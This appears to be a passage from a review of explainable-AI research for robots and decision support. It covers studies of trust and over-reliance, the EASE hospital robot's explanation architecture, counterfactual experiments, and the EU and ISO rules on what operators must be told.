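*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. These two errors matter most for safety, and a study has to report both, because an operator who obeys every alarm never rejects a correct one but also accepts every false one.

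Trust can rise a lot without a clear change in performance. In *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), people who worked with a robot that interacted responsively rated their trust at 67, against 39 in the control group (p = 0.004). Their task accuracy was 66% against 60%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.47). The experiment changed the robot's behaviour, not its explanations, and with 24 people in the analysis it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. People can also be wrong about how well they understand a robot, so Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Mental Models*, tracked users' actual and self-reported understanding separately, week by week.

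### A doctor and an administrator

The designers of the hospital system EASE have also worked out who should get which explanation. Bersani, Camilli and colleagues, in *Architecting Explainable Service Robots* (2023), write each requirement as a triple $\langle X, G, C\rangle$, where $X$ is the thing to explain, $G$ is the group of people who need the explanation, and $C$ is the set of features it may mention. The designers then assign an explanation method to each triple. Their example has two:

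| | Doctor | System administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to understand | The patient's fatigue | The chance of mission success |
| Features | Patient, doctor and robot | The same, plus the robot controller's settings |
| Method | LIME | Partial dependence plots |
| Predictor | Random forest | Gradient boosting |

The controller's settings include how far the patient may fall behind before the robot waits, and how tired the patient may get before the robot lets them rest. Bersani and colleagues leave these settings out of the doctor's version because a doctor could not interpret them.

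They also define six levels of explainability. At the lowest level, the need for explanations is ignored. At the second, it is recognised and the system collects data. The next two levels add local and global explanations. At the top two, several agents contribute data for those explanations, because the robot's own sensors might not show, for example, how fast the doctor is walking. The architecture is designed for these top levels. Sensors publish readings during the mission, a monitor for each agent passes on the relevant ones, and the software builds an explanation on request. It stores every message, so it can rebuild the explanation for an earlier moment.

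The model checker evaluated 1,000 random missions to train the predictors. Accuracy levelled off at about 600 training missions, which took 6.5 days to simulate.

In the doctor's example, the predicted fatigue is 79%. The patient's old age has the largest weight towards fatigue, 0.31, and a robot speed above 82.3 cm/s has a weight of −0.29. The doctor's walking speed and starting position also raise the prediction, and the doctor can change both. Changing these two values lowers the predicted fatigue to 43%, and neither feature is then among the top five reasons.

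Both percentages come from the predictor. No patient walked the route, and Bersani and colleagues do not report a model-checker result for the changed mission. The predictor's mean squared error of about 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of ten percentage points, so a drop of 36 points is probably more than noise. But the doctor changed two things at once, and the example doesn't show which one helped. Also, the doctor can choose a starting position only before the mission begins.

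The example's text gives the doctor's walking speed as 65.9 to 82.4 cm/s, but the chart shows that range for the patient and 64.8 to 82.2 cm/s for the doctor. A busy doctor could also confuse two such similar lines, since the people who built the system did.

Leaving out the controller's settings also has a drawback. The administrator's plots support letting fatigue reach 80%, the highest value tested, because missions then succeed more often. A doctor who wants a less tired patient never sees that setting, although it controls when the patient rests. The administrator gains little from it, since the average predicted success in the plots varies only between about 0.26 and 0.33. Somebody has to weigh that gain against the patients' fatigue, but neither explanation shows both.

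Bersani and colleagues judged the explanations themselves. No doctor or administrator took part, so the example shows that the software works but not whether a doctor would understand the chart or make the same changes.

### Two experiments with counterfactuals

In *Inverse Counterfactual for AI-Assisted Decision Support* (2025), Ramon Alaman, Lafond and colleagues tested whether people can produce useful counterfactuals themselves. Their assistant learns how a person decides and alerts them when a new choice departs from the pattern. In the study, 44 students and employees at a Canadian university acted as pilots avoiding bad weather. In each case they could stay on course, divert to either side or fly over the weather.

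After 130 ordinary cases, participants worked through 20 in which they also named their second-best option and changed one feature to make that option the better one. The assistant learned from these counterfactuals for half of the participants and from 20 ordinary choices for the other half. It then gave advice on 20 new cases.

| | With counterfactuals | Without | Effect size $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
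| Agreement with first choice | 58.9% | 71.8% | 0.39 |
| Agreement with final choice | 72.3% | 85.9% | 0.45 |

Going by these averages, people switched to the assistant's option in about a third of disagreements in the counterfactual group and about half in the other group. When the researchers retrained each person's assistant the other way, the gap narrowed to 63.6% versus 67.5% (p = 0.06), so some of the original difference probably came from the participants themselves. Within the counterfactual group, people who had made larger edits tended to reject more advice (rank correlation 0.50).

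The task had no correct answer, so agreement does not measure the quality of a decision. The result is still relevant to robots because it suggests that many people struggle to find the small change that would lead to a different decision, even when they may alter only one feature. A worker who questions Xu and colleagues' dialogue robot has to think of such changes without help.

In the second experiment, reported in *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025), participants fed plants to an invented creature without knowing which were good for it. One group got no help. The other two could ask for counterfactual suggestions after a failed attempt, one group from DiCE and the other from UFCE, which lets users set the range within which each feature may change. The analysis included 70 people: 24 without help, 20 with UFCE and 26 with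 DiCE.

Both groups that received suggestions scored higher than the control group, and UFCE users scored higher than DiCE users. By the usual conversion from the test statistic, group membership accounts for about a third of the variation in ranked scores, a large effect. People who received suggestions were also better at naming the plants that mattered.

Trust in the system did not differ between the three groups (p = 0.951), although the paper's abstract lists trust among the improvements. UFCE users were more confident in the suggestions than DiCE users ($r$ = 0.29) and felt safer relying on them ($r$ = 0.43), but three other questions about trust in the suggestions showed no significant difference.

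The game does not test over-reliance, the main danger of a safety classifier. The model that produced the predictions also determined the creature's health, so a suggestion that was right according to the model always worked. The control group had no help of any kind, so the higher scores may partly reflect being given answers. The plant judgements are better evidence that people learned something.

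### When explanations increase agreement with wrong advice

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured acceptance and rejection separately, in a task where the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. People followed more of the correct advice with the richest display than with the plainest (77.4% versus 67.8%), but they overruled less of the wrong advice (35.4% versus 43.8%). They agreed with the AI more often in general and got no better at telling good advice from bad.

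Their overall accuracy still rose, from about 62% to 67%, because most of the advice was right. The richer display is an improvement by that measure, but people would have reached 75% if they had followed every piece of advice.

With the same shift, hospital staff would act on roughly five more of the 48 true alarms and roughly five more of the 59 false ones in the earlier example of 1,000 missions. That may be worthwhile where a failure can hurt a patient. But staff would also accept more "safe" labels, including those on missed failures, where their own judgement may be the only protection left. These estimates are extrapolated from a different task, and real staff might respond differently to alarms and to reassurance.

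*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) found that people given explanations over-relied on advice more, and that their greater trust and understanding partly accounted for this. Those who found the explanations useful rejected good advice less often but accepted bad advice more often, and the two effects cancelled out. Actual understanding of the features, unlike the perceived usefulness of the explanations, was associated with better joint performance. These are correlations, so they don't prove that teaching people about the features would help.

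Expertise only partly protects people against wrong AI suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI suggested a wrong label without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the lay participants 75.5%. Highlighting the relevant text made no notable difference. When the AI explained its suggestion only in writing, the tutors' advantage was no longer significant. These rates include mistakes people would have made unaided, though participants who saw no AI suggestion made significantly fewer mistakes.

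*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated this answer, even though the advice was usually wrong. People gave more wrong answers and felt more confident. Paying them for accuracy helped, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI. This is a reason to start a robot's reference check automatically after an alarm, since an operator who feels sure may never ask for it.

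#### Designs against over-reliance

*Show me the evidence* (2026) describes two families of countermeasures. The first makes people consider the evidence themselves. Cognitive forcing, for instance, may require a person to commit to a decision before seeing the advice, and evaluative AI presents evidence for and against the options. The second tries to show people how reliable the system is by explaining its output or stating its certainty. The results above are a reason not to depend on explanations alone.

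Cognitive forcing takes time that an operator beside a moving robot doesn't have. It fits better after the robot has taken its safe action, when someone has to decide whether to restart. The display could have the operator enter what they see in the workspace before it shows the explanation of the classifier's prediction. An operator who enters "a coat on a hook" has made that observation before the explanation could influence it. None of these studies tested this on a robot alarm, so it remains a design suggestion.

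*Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes soft protection, which warns people and explains the hazard, from hard protection, which prevents the dangerous action. A person who misjudges the situation can override a warning. Hard protection avoids this but can startle people who don't expect the machine to intervene. Explaining the robot's stopping rules is therefore useful during training, before anyone experiences a stop.

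### Which form for which question

Most comparisons between forms of explanation come from office tasks. In a loan experiment, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found that people understood counterfactuals less well than feature weights (p = 0.015). Twelve participants called rules useful and easy to follow, and twelve complained that the rules lacked reasoning. Counterfactuals succeeded in the feeding game, however, possibly because players could try each suggestion and watch the result, which someone judging a loan application cannot do.

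The software's criteria for a good counterfactual also differ from people's. The two studies in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that closeness and a small number of changes often fail to capture what users want, because people differ in which features they find hard to change. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), which drew on about 200 respondents, found that satisfaction depends mostly on whether a change seems feasible and whether people trust it to work. This favours suggesting only changes that an operator can make with the robot's actual controls.

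The evidence for heat maps comes from more realistic tasks. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) tested domain experts on a copy of a real inspection job at Siemens and on a medical task, giving them either a prediction alone or a prediction with a heat map. It found that the heat maps improved performance. Inspectors have a still image and time to look at it, whereas an operator usually has these only after the robot has stopped.

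The time limits in this table are inferences from the methods' speed and the tasks above. The last column separates experimental evidence from further inference.

| Operator's question | Time available | Suitable form | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the robot doing? | Seconds | The alarm, the safe action and one short reason | Inference |
| What if I slow the robot down? | Several seconds | A direct query to the classifier | Inference; the answer is exact for the classifier |
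| What would clear the alarm? | Minutes | Counterfactuals that passed a reference check | Evidence of benefit from a game; the reference check is an inference |
| When will this alarm occur again? | Training or review | Rules, with their precision | Evidence from students, who applied anchors faster than weights |
| Which features mattered? | Review | Weights, with the baseline or kernel width | Evidence from loans that people understand them better than counterfactuals |
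| What did the camera react to? | Review | Heat map | Evidence from inspection experts, not robot operators |

In a field study of how robots should explain their failures to older adults, *When to explain* (Love, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) found that preferences were unstable and depended on the setting, so a survey of preferences would not settle the choice either.

### What the law requires a user to be told

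As of December 2026, no provision of the EU's AI Act, its Machinery Regulation or ISO 10218:2025 requires a robot to give its operator feature weights, a rule or a counterfactual for each prediction. The AI Act's closest provisions are Articles 13, 14 and 86. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisation using them to interpret their output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system can understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance on it and override it. Article 86 covers individual decisions, but it gives the right to an explanation to the person affected, and only for uses on a separate list that includes recruitment and credit scoring.

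An amendment in July 2026 removed most robots from the direct scope of these articles. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few provisions apply. The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect Articles 13 and 14 but need not reflect Article 86. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis by the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP, notes that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

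A hospital robot that legally counts as a medical device stays under the AI Act itself. The amendment postponed the Act's high-risk rules for products to 2 August 2028. The high-risk rules for uses on the separate list start on 2 December 2027.

The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component. An AI system that only assists users or improves efficiency does not have a safety function. A collision predictor that can stop the robot clearly does. EASE's classifier is a harder case because it predicts whether a mission will finish in time. It could still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone, for example by leaving an unsteady patient alone.

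The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), comes nearest to requiring an explanation during operation. Where relevant, machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must communicate to operators, in a comprehensible way, what they are going to do and why. The message "Slowing down because a person is near" would probably satisfy this requirement, which does not call for an account of how a classifier computed its score. It is debatable whether a classifier that stops learning before delivery counts as self-evolving. In machines that do count, software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year so that authorities can check compliance, but the operator has no right to see this record.

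The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and the Machinery Directive of 2006 remains in force until then. A 2023 correction, documented by the machinery-safety company IBF Solutions, shifted the start date by six days, and the July 2026 amendment did not change it.

ISO 10218:2025 also covers the information that comes with an industrial robot, such as stopping times and descriptions of the certified safety functions. It does not require similar information about the individual predictions of a learned classifier that runs on top of those functions.
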